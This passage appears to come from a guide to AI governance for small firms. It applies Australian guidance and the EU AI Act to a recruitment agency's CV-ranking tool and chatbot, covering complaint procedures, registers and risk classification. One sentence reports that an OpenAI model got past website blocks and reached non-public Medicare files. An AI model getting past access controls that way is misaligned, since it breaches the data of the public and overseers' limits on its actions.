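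Some starting actions also depend on later ones. The centre tells beginners to match their monitoring to the risk levels in their risk assessment, but lists assessing the risks of each use as a next step. Applicants can challenge a decision from the start, but the agency may not yet have a way to explain it. Ines would have the power to stop the CV tool before the agency had planned how to work without it. An agency with a tool like this would do better to treat training, risk assessment, explanations and a fallback as starting actions too.

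### Human control in the two versions

The versions differ, for example, in how they treat the sixth practice, "Maintain human control", which *Foundations* covers in four actions. Its advice on how much oversight a system needs is concrete enough for a recruiter to use, because it allows automated monitoring instead of human review when the stakes are low.

The *Implementation guidance* has eight items on the same practice and omits that rule of thumb. It requires oversight throughout a system's life and training for everyone who oversees or uses it, and it doesn't suggest that the training can wait. Half of the items are about retiring a system. A firm should decide in advance what would make it stop using the tool, who would manage the shutdown, how to get its data out and whom to tell. These questions matter to a small buyer because a supplier can close or discontinue a product, but *Foundations*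 covers them only by advising firms to keep an alternative for critical functions.

The longer version also marks some items "DEV" for developers or "DEP" for deployers. Unmarked items are for both. Eleven of the 74 items are for developers only, which leaves 63 for a deployer. The only item marked DEP alone is about telling developers of faults, incidents and unexpected bias, as far as privacy and commercial confidentiality allow. The marks are therefore most useful to a small firm for identifying items it can skip.

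The marks also show a problem in *Foundations*, which has none and tells every organisation to "build in human override points". The *Implementation guidance* makes developers responsible for building mechanisms for human control. The agency cannot add a pause button to software it rents, but it can find out before renting whether the software has one, decide who may press it, and make sure that recruiters can reject the ranking even if there is no button.

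### The laws that bind deployers anyway

The National Artificial Intelligence Centre lists general laws that may apply when AI causes harm. The table applies the most relevant ones to the Brisbane agency.

| Law | What it demands | How the agency could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Consumer Law | No misleading conduct; services performed with due care and skill | The chatbot tells candidates that a three-month post is permanent |
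| Privacy Act | Accurate, secure and open handling of personal information | The CV tool attributes one applicant's work history to another |
| Anti-discrimination laws and the Fair Work Act | No unfavourable treatment because of attributes such as age, sex, disability or family responsibilities | The tool marks down applicants who took parental leave, and recruiters follow the ranking |
| Negligence | Reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm to people to whom the firm owes a duty of care | The tool misreads a licence, nobody checks it, and an unqualified forklift driver injures a colleague |
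| Directors' duties | Care and diligence in running the company, including its risks from AI and data | The owner keeps the tool running after Ines reports bad rankings |

Whether the agency broke a law in any of these cases would depend on the facts. The centre also mentions defamation, copyright, and work health and safety law. The consumer law can also protect the agency. Its guarantees cover some purchases between businesses, and a supplier may breach them if its CV tool doesn't work as promised.

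Good records would help the agency more under some of these laws than others. Negligence and directors' duties depend on whether someone took reasonable care, so a spreadsheet of Friday checks would be useful evidence. A court might also use the government's guidance to judge what a careful firm does, although it doesn't have to. A misleading statement can breach the consumer law no matter how careful the agency was, so preventing wrong answers from the chatbot matters more than documenting the effort to prevent them.

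### The disclosure rule of December 2026

From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act's principles must describe in their privacy policies certain uses of software for automated decisions. The *ADM Issues Paper* (2026) from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the privacy regulator, traces this rule to a 2024 amendment of the Act.

The rule applies if three conditions are met:

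- The organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making it.
- The program uses personal information.
- The decision could reasonably be expected to have a significant effect on someone's rights or interests.

The agency's CV ranking very probably meets all three. The rule covers ordinary software as well as AI and can apply even when a person makes the final decision, as HopgoodGanim Lawyers explains in *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*. OAIC's *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026) likewise refers to programs that "make or inform" decisions. Having a recruiter decide every rejection is good practice, but it would not exempt the agency from the rule.

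*Transparency in automated decision-making*, by the law firm Hamilton Locke, says the privacy policy must state what kinds of personal information the programs use, which kinds of decisions they make alone and which they help with. The agency could write: "We use software that reads your CV and application form and ranks the applicants for each vacancy. A recruiter considers the ranking when deciding whom to put forward." The agency cannot leave out applicants whose CVs were already on file. Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act* points out that the rule covers every decision made after it starts, even if the organisation collected the information earlier.

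This is a weaker form of transparency than the EU's. The information goes into a document that few applicants read, and the rule does not require the agency to explain an individual rejection. The rule is still binding, and on 3 December the OAIC (2026) announced its first infringement and compliance notices, issued under its new enforcement powers.

Most small firms will probably be exempt from the rule. *Privacy Act, 10 December 2026* (2026), a guide by the software vendor leymish/labs, explains that the Act generally covers businesses with an annual turnover above A$3 million, and most Australian businesses earn far less. The Act also covers some smaller businesses whatever their turnover, including those that trade in personal information, contractors to the federal government, and health services that hold health information, such as a two-chair dental practice.

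The Brisbane agency should not count on the exemption. Turnover includes all income, so an agency that employs temporary workers and bills clients for their wages can pass A$3 million with only a few office staff. An agency with lower turnover would have to consider whether it trades in personal information, because clients pay it to introduce candidates. It should remain exempt if the candidates have agreed to this. Sprintlaw's *Automated Decision Making* notes that the Act's separate exemption for employee records does not necessarily cover job applicants, so that exemption may not help either.

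The turnover test exempts firms based on their income, regardless of the harm they could do. An agency with a turnover of A$2 million can use the same software to reject as many people as an agency with twice the turnover. The consumer and anti-discrimination laws have no comparable threshold, and neither does the right, in force since June 2025, to sue over a serious invasion of privacy.

### A new portal and new proposals

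In May 2026 the government opened AI.gov.au, a website that gathers its advice on AI. GovTech Review's *National AI Centre launches online portal aimed at SMEs* (2026) describes a first release for small and medium-sized firms and not-for-profits, with the adoption guidance, advice on AI-generated content, courses, an events calendar and a directory of Australian AI businesses. Much of this was already on the industry department's website. The portal makes the guidance easier to find, which helps owners with little time, but it creates no new duties.

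Binding rules may follow, though they would mostly affect companies other than small deployers. In July the government announced Australian Standards for AI, which it expected to make law early in 2027. *AI in Australia's interests*, the announcement by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, concentrates on the energy and water use of large data centres and on the use of creative works to train AI.

In June an OpenAI model got past website blocks and reached non-public files in a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government then proposed six duties for "frontier AI companies" on 10 November. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) lists them: security controls, management of serious model risks, independent evaluations, rapid incident reports, published safety frameworks and compliance with standards as they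 change. A new regulator could impose significant penalties. The government defines frontier AI companies as developers of the most advanced models, so the duties would not apply to a recruitment agency that uses such a model through a chatbot.

The government accepted all 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare incident. One is to consider a criminal offence of "failure to prevent" harm. The offence would apply to a company "responsible for developing an AI model" that behaves harmfully (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026), but not to that company's customers. The government has not yet said when it will introduce legislation for the six duties.

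Small deployers have more reason to watch a less publicised set of priorities from July. Henry Fraser, of Queensland University of Technology's law school, lists five: a digital duty of care, further privacy reform, AI safety at work, consumer risks such as surveillance pricing, and rules for the government's own automated decisions. The Attorney-General's Department says the duty of care would fall on AI companies. But privacy reform and workplace rules could apply to any employer, and a new privacy law could reopen debate over the small-business exemption.

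If the November proposals become law, the developer of the language model behind the agency's CV tool may have to publish a safety framework and report incidents. The software company that turned the model into a ranking tool would have no such duty unless it also built frontier models. Yet that company decides how the tool scores CVs, and the agency would still depend on it to say honestly how well the scoring works.

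## How a principle is rewritten as a check

The EU AI Act and the Australian guidance do not set out day-to-day procedures, so the agency has to decide who handles a complaint, how quickly, and what counts as settling it. Researchers and governments have published many tools to help with this step, but most are poorly suited to small buyers.

In *From What to How*, Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) narrowed more than 1,000 search results to 425 sources and sorted the tools they found by five ethical principles and seven stages of a system's life, from business case to monitoring. The largest group of tools, mostly statistical methods, helped developers explain a model's output during testing. There were very few tools for deployment, when a system goes live. One was a list of questions for policy and legal advocates who examine automated systems in public services, which would not help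 a recruiter much. Most of the tools came with little advice on how to use them.

Some of this gap exists because the researchers were looking for tools that developers could use, but later work also suggests a gap. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022) found that most ethics toolkits supported technical work, and recommended more help with non-technical work, such as asking the people affected what fairness means to them. *The Third Moment of AI Ethics* (2025), which builds a new tool from the same grid, still lists the advocates' questions under deployment.

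In *Ethics as a service*, Morley, Elhalal and colleagues (2021) explain why an AI ethics tool can fail even when people use it. A tool that is too flexible lets a firm pick whichever reading of a principle suits the firm, while one that is too strict imposes a single answer where society has not agreed on any. Many tools identify a problem but don't make clear how to fix it or who should. Firms also tend to treat a tool as a one-off test, which can leave them falsely reassured.

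Their remedy is to keep the procedure the same for every firm and let the content vary. An independent board writes the ethical code, sets the process, approves a list of tools and audits the firm. The firm decides what each principle means in its own setting, chooses from the approved tools and publishes its reasons. Several of the researchers worked for Digital Catapult, a British organisation that supports start-ups and was piloting part of this idea, and they said nobody yet knew whether it would work. *Crossing the principle-practice gap in AI ethics with ethical problem-solving* (2024) noted that how the service would operate and what it would contain were still being researched. For an agency of 18 people, the closest equivalent to the board might be a trade association that publishes a model complaints procedure. Without one, the agency has to do the board's work as well as its own.

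### The six steps

An agency without specialists can do the rewriting in six steps:

1. Name the harm that the principle guards against in this particular use.
2. Find the moment at which someone could still catch that harm.
3. Give the task to a person who has the power to act at that moment.
4. Write the action so that a colleague could carry it out from the page alone.
5. Set a standard that two people would apply alike.
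6. Decide what to record and what happens if the check fails.

The agency names the harm before it chooses a person, because until then nobody can tell what powers that person will need. Sometimes the agency can't complete step two with the tool as it is. If software sends rejections the instant an application arrives, nobody can catch a mistake before it reaches the applicant, so the agency would have to change how the tool works before it could write a useful check.

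People mistakenly believe they have done step five more often than any other step. The agency can easily test it by having two recruiters separately apply the wording to the same ten old cases and compare their answers. If they disagree on three cases, the wording needs more work, even if its author thought it was clear.

*Crossing the principle-practice gap* criticises one framework for having many steps and relying on firms to impose it on themselves. Both objections also apply to a small firm's own checks. They are a reason to write only a handful of checks, for the uses that could do most harm, and none for minor matters such as a writing assistant's punctuation.

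### A rejected applicant complains

For the agency, the principle that people can challenge AI decisions is meant to prevent a qualified person from losing the chance of a job because software misread her CV and nobody corrected the mistake. Describing the harm this specifically rules out some easy responses, such as a feedback form that nobody answers.

After sending the rejection email, the agency can still correct the mistake until the client appoints someone. Suppose clients usually hold interviews two weeks after the agency sends its rejections. The email then has to say where to complain, and the agency has to decide on any complaint within days. If it took a month, the applicant might get an apology but would have lost the chance at the job.

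Ines reads a sample of rejections every Friday, so she may have approved the one in dispute. The agency therefore gives complaints to Tomas, a recruiter, unless he worked on the vacancy, in which case Ines handles them. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre advises that people who review complaints should be able to start putting things right where the firm is obliged to. Tomas therefore needs to be able to add the applicant to the shortlist and phone the client without asking the owner. He also needs to be able to switch the tool off.

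A colleague sends Tomas the CV and the written criteria as they stood on the day of the rejection, but not the ranking. Tomas upholds the complaint if the applicant meets every essential criterion. Two recruiters will agree on whether an applicant has "at least two years of payroll work" but not on whether they have "good communication skills", so the agency has to define that phrase or take it off the essential list.

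The standard becomes less reliable when more people qualify than the client wants to see. Tomas then has to compare the applicant with the lowest-placed candidate who went forward, and uphold the complaint if the applicant meets more of the desirable criteria than that candidate. Recruiters will disagree about this comparison more often. The agency can accept that as long as it knows which part of its standard is less reliable.

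Tomas replies within five working days and explains his decision using the criteria. He might write that the vacancy required a forklift licence, that her CV does not mention one, and that he will look again if she sends a copy. If he upholds the complaint, he puts her forward to the client, or for the next comparable vacancy if the post has gone. *Responsible AI in Business* notes that companies may also have to justify their pre-selection to works councils, which are elected staff representatives. The same written reasons would serve for that.

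The record contains the vacancy, both dates, the outcome, the reasons, Tomas's name and the probable cause of any error. The cause should come from a short fixed list, such as a foreign qualification, a gap in employment, an unusual page layout or wrongly entered criteria. If recruiters used free text instead, one might write "layout problem" and another "tool missed half the CV" for the same fault, and the repeated fault would be easy to miss.

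The agency stops using the tool after two upheld complaints with the same cause. Recruiters then read applications by hand, and the agency sends both cases to the supplier with the personal details removed. The tool stays off until the supplier has explained the fault and the tool has processed both CVs correctly on a second run. If a recruiter entered the wrong criteria, the supplier has nothing to repair, so the agency corrects its own form. A single complaint can be enough if it triggers the legal duty to suspend the tool.

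A threshold of two complaints makes sense if few rejected applicants complain. Suppose the tool wrongly rejects five qualified people a week for the same reason, and one in a hundred of them complains. The agency would receive one such complaint every 20 weeks on average, so the second would arrive after about 40 weeks, when the tool had already wrongly rejected about 200 people. With a threshold of five, the wait would be nearly two years. A rule that counted only complaints from the same quarter would rarely stop the tool. Because complaints reveal faults so slowly, the agency still needs Ines to look for wrongful rejections among the people who don't complain.

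### Disclosure and incidents

The same steps give shorter checks for telling people about AI and for dealing with incidents.

| Step | "Tell people when AI is used" | "Deal with incidents" |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | An applicant takes the chatbot's answer for a recruiter's promise, or never learns that software ranked her | A known fault keeps affecting people while staff work out whose job it is |
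| Moment | The first Monday of the month, and after any change to the website | As soon as anyone at the agency notices a wrong output |
| Person | The office manager, who can edit the site and take the chatbot offline | The owner, or Ines in the owner's absence; either may stop any tool |
| Action | Start a chat and an application on a phone, as a stranger would | Stop the affected function, save the output, list the people affected, tell the supplier |
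| Standard | The chat notice appears before the first answer; the form mentions the ranking above the "send" button | The function is off within an hour; the people affected hear from the agency within two working days |
| Record | Two dated screenshots | Times, cause, people affected, who approved the restart |
| If it fails | The chatbot or form goes offline until the notice is back | The owner finds out what caused the delay and changes the procedure |

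A screenshot can prove that a notice was displayed, but not that anybody understood it. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, a set of checks from Singapore, suggests using interviews or questionnaires to find out what test users misunderstand. The agency could simply ask the next five candidates it phones whether they knew that software had ranked their application. If three say no, the notice's wording has failed.

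Staff need a definition of an incident that they can apply quickly. The agency might count any wrong output that reached someone outside the firm or influenced a decision about them. Under that definition, a chatbot quoting the wrong salary to a candidate is an incident, while a wrong salary in a draft advertisement is a near miss if the recruiter corrects it before it is published. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre considers it good practice to report near misses as well, and the agency can record them in the same log.

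Many firms seem to have nothing of this kind. Sharma's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* draws on readiness assessments at about a dozen organisations. When Sharma asked for the escalation path, the threshold for suspending a system or a template for recording the event, the room often went quiet. The evidence is a consultant's experience with clients rather than a survey, but the three items are a good minimum for a small firm.

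### What published toolkits offer

A firm can use a published toolkit instead of writing its checks from scratch. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) drafted one, *AI Management Essentials* (2024), for organisations of any size, but mainly for smaller firms and start-ups. The table compares it with AI Verify, the short version of the Australian guidance, and the Digital Catapult framework that Morley and colleagues describe.

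| Toolkit | Intended users | Length | Skill needed | What passing means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Management Essentials | Mainly smaller firms and start-ups that develop or use AI | 54 questions in 10 sections | Broad knowledge of the firm's governance; DSIT suggests a chief technology officer or software engineer for technical questions | The draft has no scores; DSIT planned a rating for each section |
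| AI Verify | Owners and developers of AI systems, compliance teams, auditors | 11 principles; 106 checks in the online version, more in the PDF | Often technical, such as tracking versions of source code | The firm marks "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and points to evidence |
| Digital Catapult framework | AI start-ups working with Digital Catapult | Seven principles with questions for each | Knowledge of the product, with help from an ethics board | No pass mark; the questions prompt discussion |
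| *Foundations* | Organisations new to AI | 30 actions | Ordinary management | No pass mark |

Of the four, AI Management Essentials looks the most suitable for the agency, but DSIT has decided not to publish a final version. *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool*, the government's response to its consultation, last updated in February 2026, drew on 65 replies. Most respondents liked the idea and the structure. They also reported that non-specialists would struggle with technical terms and subjective questions, and that some questions were about training data, which buyers of finished AI systems often cannot see. DSIT concluded that the tool's scope was too broad and now plans guidance for small and medium-sized firms that deploy AI instead.

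The draft is still a useful list of topics, but firms answer most of it by ticking boxes about themselves. Respondents pointed out that the government would need some kind of audit if it used the answers in public purchasing. The research network Responsible AI UK also asked for more precision and clearer terms, according to the University of Southampton's *Responsible AI UK Response to the AIME Tool Consultation*.

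AI Verify comes closer to a check because it names an outcome, a process and the evidence for each item. But the agency would have to mark many items "not applicable" for the CV tool, since it cannot record the settings someone else used to train the model. The evidence is also often just a document. To show that it tells users about incidents, a company needs a communication plan, and an unedited template might be enough. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) said an earlier version set no ethical standards and had "no pass or fail". That is reasonable for a framework that has to fit banks and airlines, but it leaves the agency to decide what is good enough.

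The British draft includes a yes-or-no question that still needs a lot of work: "Do you respond to concerns in a timely manner?" DSIT acknowledges that timeliness is subjective and suggests 72 hours as a rule of thumb, borrowed from the deadline for reporting data breaches. But an automatic email sent within a minute could count as a response. The 72-hour limit is also far too long when a chatbot is misquoting salaries to every visitor, and needlessly short for a careful second reading of a CV over a weekend.

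In a usable version for the agency, the office manager opens the complaint log on the first working day of each month and compares the date of each concern with the date of the reply. A reply counts only if it contains a decision and a reason. It is due within one working day if the fault could still affect other people, and within five working days otherwise. If a reply is late or missing, the owner hears about it that day and takes over the case. The office manager notes the number of concerns and late replies, and signs the entry.

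An empty log would pass this check every month, but it may be empty because the complaints address doesn't work. After three months without a complaint, the office manager should therefore send a test message to that address from a private account.

### What the rewriting leaves out

Rewriting "timely" as a check preserves its meaning fairly well, because people who disagree about it mostly disagree about a number. "Fairness" is harder to rewrite because its definitions can conflict. Suppose 60 men and 40 women apply for a post, 30 of the men and 10 of the women meet the criteria, and the client wants to see 20 qualified people. The two rules in the table then lead to different shortlists.

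| Rule | Men put forward | Women put forward | Share of all men and women | Share of qualified men and women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same share of all applicants | 12 | 8 | 20% and 20% | 40% and 80% |
| Same share of qualified applicants | 15 | 5 | 25% and 12.5% | 50% and 50% |

No selection of 20 qualified people satisfies both rules. The AI Verify Testing Framework lists ten fairness measures for systems that sort people or things into categories. It suggests using a decision tree to choose among them and, where feasible, asking the affected communities which definition is right. In the British draft, a firm that answers "not for any" when asked whether it has clear definitions of fairness skips the rest of the section, so the firms that have thought least about fairness answer the fewest questions about it.

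The agency has already chosen a definition, probably without noticing. Ines on Fridays and Tomas with his complaints both look for people who met the criteria and still lost out, but neither questions the criteria. If a client insists on "five years without a career break", the tool and both recruiters can apply that rule perfectly while parents keep losing jobs to people without children. To catch this, someone would have to read the criteria before the vacancy opens, which is a separate check with its own standard.

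As a partial remedy, Morley and colleagues suggest in *Ethics as a service* that a firm write down why it chose one reading of a principle, who decided and when. For the agency, two sentences at the top of the check would be enough. They would keep the next recruiter from assuming that the check covers all of fairness, though they wouldn't settle which definition is right.

A check on accountability can record who is responsible without establishing whether that person has the authority or resources to act. The British draft includes a question about whether the firm has identified who will deal with concerns, and a firm can answer "yes" just by naming someone. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre goes further and tells firms to define each accountable person's authority and skills and to provide the necessary resources. Sharma found that teams often pointed to an organisational chart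 as proof of human oversight, when the useful evidence would have been the reviewer's authority to decide, the trigger for stepping in and a record of what happened when the system went wrong.

The agency can test Tomas's power to switch off the ranking as well as record it on a form. Once a quarter, he switches the ranking off for a morning without asking anyone. If his password doesn't work, or the owner switches the tool back on before lunch, he has less power than the form records.

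Even a successful drill covers only part of the principle. Being accountable also means answering to someone for a bad decision, and Tomas answers to the owner, who chose the tool and pays for it. Morley and colleagues recognise this problem in larger companies, where internal auditors face conflicts of interest and external ones may lack access or expertise. A firm of 18 people has no separate audit team. A client, a court or a regulator can hold the owner to account, and the agency's records give them evidence, provided the owner hasn't decided what goes into those records.

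## Listing the AI in use and sorting it by risk

A firm can only write checks for the AI it knows about. An AI register lists the systems an organisation uses, with the purpose, owner and risks of each. At an agency of 18 people it can be a spreadsheet, and a first version takes an afternoon. Sorting the entries by risk is harder, and the Australian and EU methods can produce different risk ratings for the same tool.

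### What goes in the register

Each row in the list should describe one use, because a product can have several. A row for "writing assistant" would seem to cover both drafting a job advertisement and picking five candidates from 40 CVs. If the row is for "drafting job advertisements", anyone can see that nobody has approved using the product to pick candidates.

| Field | Entry for the CV tool |
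|---|---|
| Use | Ranks applicants for office jobs |
| Product, version and supplier | Name of the tool, date of the last major update, the reseller's contact |
| Owner | Ines |
| Information that goes in | CVs, application forms, the criteria for the vacancy |
| People affected | About 300 applicants a week |
| What happens to the output | A recruiter considers the ranking and decides on every rejection |
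| Purpose stated by the provider | Dated copies of the instructions for use and the sales page |
| Risk class and reason | High-risk in the EU, because it ranks candidates |
| How to stop it | The setting that turns ranking off, and who may use it |
| Next review | A fixed date, or sooner after a major update |

The provider's stated purpose is the field a small firm is most likely to leave out, but the EU classification depends on it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count the instructions for use, sales material, public statements and technical documentation as evidence of that purpose. Sales pages change without notice, so the agency needs to save its own copy.

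Much of the AI in an ordinary office arrives as a new feature in software the firm already has. Bank and card statements are a better starting point than memory, since they show every paid subscription. For each product, the office manager can look through the settings and recent release notes for functions that draft, summarise, transcribe, score, match or recommend. If anything is still unclear, the manager can email the supplier to ask which functions use AI, which are on by default and which were added in the past year.

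This search might show that the agency's old candidate database now suggests people for each vacancy. The European Commission treats a tool as high-risk if it searches CV databases and produces a shortlist, but would exempt one that only organises the information in CVs so that recruiters can search it. The database may do both, so it needs two rows.

### Tools that nobody approved

Bank statements do not show free tools or personal accounts. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the consultancy KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Almost half of the employees who used AI at work admitted using it in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 57% said they had hidden their use. The fieldwork ended in January 2025, so current levels may differ. People also tend to under-report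 breaking rules, and the sample was not limited to small firms. Staff at a firm with no AI policy cannot break one, but they may still be entering confidential information into AI tools.

The agency will learn more by asking staff about their tasks than about AI. A recruiter asked "What did software help you write, sort or summarise last week?" will mention the note-taker in her video calls, which she may not think of as AI. The owner should promise not to punish anyone for a tool they report by a set date, and should then approve, replace or ban each one. Monitoring browsers might find more tools, but it raises its own data protection questions and encourages staff to use their phones instead.

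A ban works better if the owner finds out why people wanted the tool. If recruiters paste CVs into a free assistant because the approved tool is slow on Monday mornings, they will probably continue until someone fixes the delay.

### The seven Australian questions

Screening uses a short set of questions to identify which uses need closer assessment. The National AI Centre's *AI screening questions* lists seven yes-or-no questions that a firm should answer before it spends money on a system. If any answer is "yes", the use may need stricter oversight, and the firm should consult its senior leaders before planning in detail. A firm that answers "no" to all seven can follow its normal procedure. The table paraphrases the questions and applies them to the agency's three uses.

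| Question | CV ranking | Website chatbot | Drafting advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does it handle personal, sensitive or confidential information? | Yes | Yes, candidates type in their details | Only if recruiters enter such information about clients |
| 2. Does it deal directly with users and respond freely, without meaningful oversight? | No | Yes | No |
| 3. Does it act on its own at scale, or would people struggle to control it? | Yes, if recruiters merely confirm the ranking | Arguably, at night | No |
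| 4. Does it make or support decisions about vulnerable, marginalised or underrepresented people? | Yes | No, if it only gives information | No |
| 5. Does it operate in a regulated area, or can it have legal effects on individuals? | Probably | Probably not | Probably not |
| 6. Would harm from a wrong decision be hard to contest, reverse or put right? | Yes | Sometimes, for example if it gives a wrong closing date | No, a recruiter edits the text first |
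| 7. Does it have many purposes, or could people easily adapt it to others? | Yes, on the Centre's examples | Yes | Yes |

Some answers are debatable. Several EU countries license temporary-work agencies, so one recruiter might call everything the agency does "a regulated area" while another applies question 5 only to decisions about individuals. The agency can settle this by writing down one interpretation and using it for every tool.

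All three uses get at least one "yes", mainly because of question 7, so the rule alone does not separate them. The National AI Centre gives systems based on general-purpose language models as an example of a "yes" to that question, and such models are now behind a large share of office AI, from chatbots to meeting notes. The ranking tool gets a "yes" because it is built on one of these models, even though its interface only offers ranking.

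Question 1 is almost as broad. A chatbot that takes restaurant bookings needs a name and a phone number, so the answer to question 1 is "yes". If it uses a language model, the answer to question 7 is "yes" too. The National AI Centre describes this kind of chatbot as generally lower risk, but the rule gives it the same result as the Centre's example of a system that needs stricter control, which handles complaints and refunds automatically. A tool that forecasts application numbers from past weekly totals might get seven "no" answers, but few small firms would have worried about it anyway.

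Question 7 does cover a real danger, because nothing in the writing assistant's chat window stops a recruiter from asking it to choose between candidates. A broad question also adds little work if the response is proportionate. In a firm of 18, consulting senior leadership may mean ten minutes with the owner. But giving every tool the same ten minutes is a problem, because the Centre designed the screening to keep minor uses from taking attention away from important ones.

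The Centre attaches no scores to the questions and lets firms adapt them, so the agency can decide what each answer leads to. It would do a full risk assessment if it answered "yes" to any of questions 2 to 6, which concern control over the system and harm to people. If it answered "yes" only to 1 or 7, it would write two rules, one on what staff may enter into the tool and one on what they may not use it for. The CV tool and the chatbot would need an assessment, while drafting advertisements would need only the rules. The agency could also reword question 7 as "Could someone here use this to make a decision about a person, and what would stop them?"

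### The same uses under the EU AI Act

The EU sorts AI systems by legal category. Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment. The employment uses include filtering applications, evaluating candidates and placing targeted job advertisements. Under Article 6, a system intended for a listed use is high-risk unless an exception applies. Separate rules cover AI in regulated products such as medical devices, but the agency uses no AI of this kind.

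The European Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, are the best guide to the line between high-risk and other AI systems. They had been due by 2 February, according to Bollard, King and colleagues' *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026). Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final text by the end of the year, so details may still change. The final guidelines will not be binding.

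Article 6(3) exempts a system that falls under Annex III if it does only one of the following:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding interview times that suit everyone.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for instance by flagging biased wording in a manager's finished evaluation.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, such as inconsistencies in anonymised hiring records, and does not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.
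- It prepares for an assessment without making one, for example by converting applications into a single file format.

The European Commission reads these exceptions narrowly. It considers scoring or ranking information to be more than a procedural task, and recommending an outcome in a particular case to be more than preparatory work. There is no general exception for systems that seem harmless. The provider decides whether an exception applies, writes down its reasons and registers the system in an EU database. The Commission encourages buyers to look the system up there, although the database was not yet available in May 2026, when Data Protection Report published *Is my use case a high-risk AI system*.

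No exception applies if the system profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or how well they would do a job. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve any prediction or judgement. A tool that audits past hiring decisions can be exempt if the records are anonymous, but it is high-risk if it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who made the decisions.

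The CV tool is high-risk. It ranks applicants, which rules out the procedural and preparatory exceptions, and it very probably profiles them. The agency's rule that a recruiter decides on every rejection doesn't change the classification, because the European Commission classifies a system by its intended purpose, and human review doesn't alter that purpose. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

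The Commission's examples for recruitment do not include a website chatbot. If the agency's chatbot only answers questions about vacancies and opening hours, it does not evaluate anyone and should fall outside Annex III. One new feature could make it high-risk. The Commission treats a system as high-risk if employment agencies use it to suggest suitable vacancies to jobseekers, but not a similar tool that candidates use for themselves. A chatbot that asks about experience and turns away anyone with less than two years would be filtering applicants, which is also listed as high-risk.

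Whether a system that writes job advertisements is high-risk depends on who decides what the job requires. The European Commission would exempt the system if a recruiter has already set the tasks and qualifications, but would classify it as high-risk if it works out the qualifications itself from a general description of the job. A recruiter who types "write an advertisement for a payroll clerk" may get one that requires a university degree the client never mentioned. People without degrees then don't apply, so Ines and Tomas never see their CVs.

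The agency can guard against this with a short check. Before opening the assistant, the recruiter saves the list of requirements agreed with the client. On the first Monday of each month, the office manager compares five advertisements with their lists and notes the result. The agency removes any requirement that is not on the list unless the client confirms it in writing.

### Where the two methods differ

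| | Australian questions | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who sorts | The firm that wants to use the system | Mainly the provider, under the supervision of the authorities |
| What counts | How the firm will use the system | The purpose the provider states |
| Effect of human review | Can change the answers to questions 2 and 3 | None on whether a use is listed; limited relevance to the exceptions |
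| General-purpose tools | A "yes" to question 7 | High-risk if the provider's material does not consistently exclude high-risk uses |
| Consequence | Closer attention | Legal duties |

The two methods give the same result for the CV tool but not for the chatbot, which gets at least three "yes" answers to the Australian questions but is not high-risk under the EU rules as long as it only provides information. The agency can use the EU class to identify its legal duties and the Australian questions to help find harms those duties don't cover. For example, a candidate could lose out by turning down another job because the chatbot described a three-month post as permanent.

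Both methods have difficulty with general-purpose assistants. Under the Commission's draft, an assistant presented as suitable for almost anything counts as high-risk unless its maker consistently excludes high-risk uses. One line in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the assistant sorting CVs. A strict reading could cover many popular assistants, even in firms that use them only to write emails. If the maker excludes hiring throughout its material, the assistant is not high-risk, but an agency that uses it to choose candidates risks becoming the provider of a high-risk system. The copy of the maker's terms in the register is therefore most important for general-purpose assistants, even though they seem the least dangerous.

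### How often people get it wrong

*Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) gives the clearest figures on uncertainty, but it used an earlier version of the Act. The German organisation appliedAI examined 106 AI systems for business use and classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk. It could not clearly place the other 40%. The final Act and the draft guidelines have since settled some of those cases. The figures also cover only specialists' uncertainty, so they do not show how often a small firm confidently puts a system in the wrong class.

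The draft guidelines also contain an error. They describe the tool that organises CVs as performing a "narrow procedural task" but cite the paragraph for preparatory tasks. The tool is exempt either way, but the mismatch may confuse a recruiter who tries to follow the reasoning.

McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* offers employers a simpler rule. A system that materially influences a decision about someone's career, livelihood or rights is likely to be high-risk, while one that only handles logistics, gives information or reviews past decisions probably is not. This works well for the CV tool and the interview scheduler, but less well for the assistant that adds a degree requirement to a job advertisement, because a recruiter may not see adding that line as a decision about anyone's career.

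Free online checkers take a firm through the classification step by step. The Commission's Compliance Checker is part of its AI Act information platform, which also has a searchable version of the Act and a service desk for questions. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, runs a similar questionnaire. Users answer questions about their organisation's role, whether it has modified the system and what the system does, then get a list of the duties that may apply. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) described a draft template for fundamental rights assessments that was then open for comment. The Commission's platform will eventually host it as an automated form.

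Such checkers are useful for finding the relevant articles, but their results depend on what the user enters. A recruiter who does not realise that ranking CVs is profiling may answer the question about profiling wrongly and get the wrong list of duties. The agency can test whether a checker is up to date by entering a recruitment tool. If the result gives August 2026 as the start of the high-risk duties, the checker has not been updated for the July amendment.

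### Asking a chatbot for legal advice

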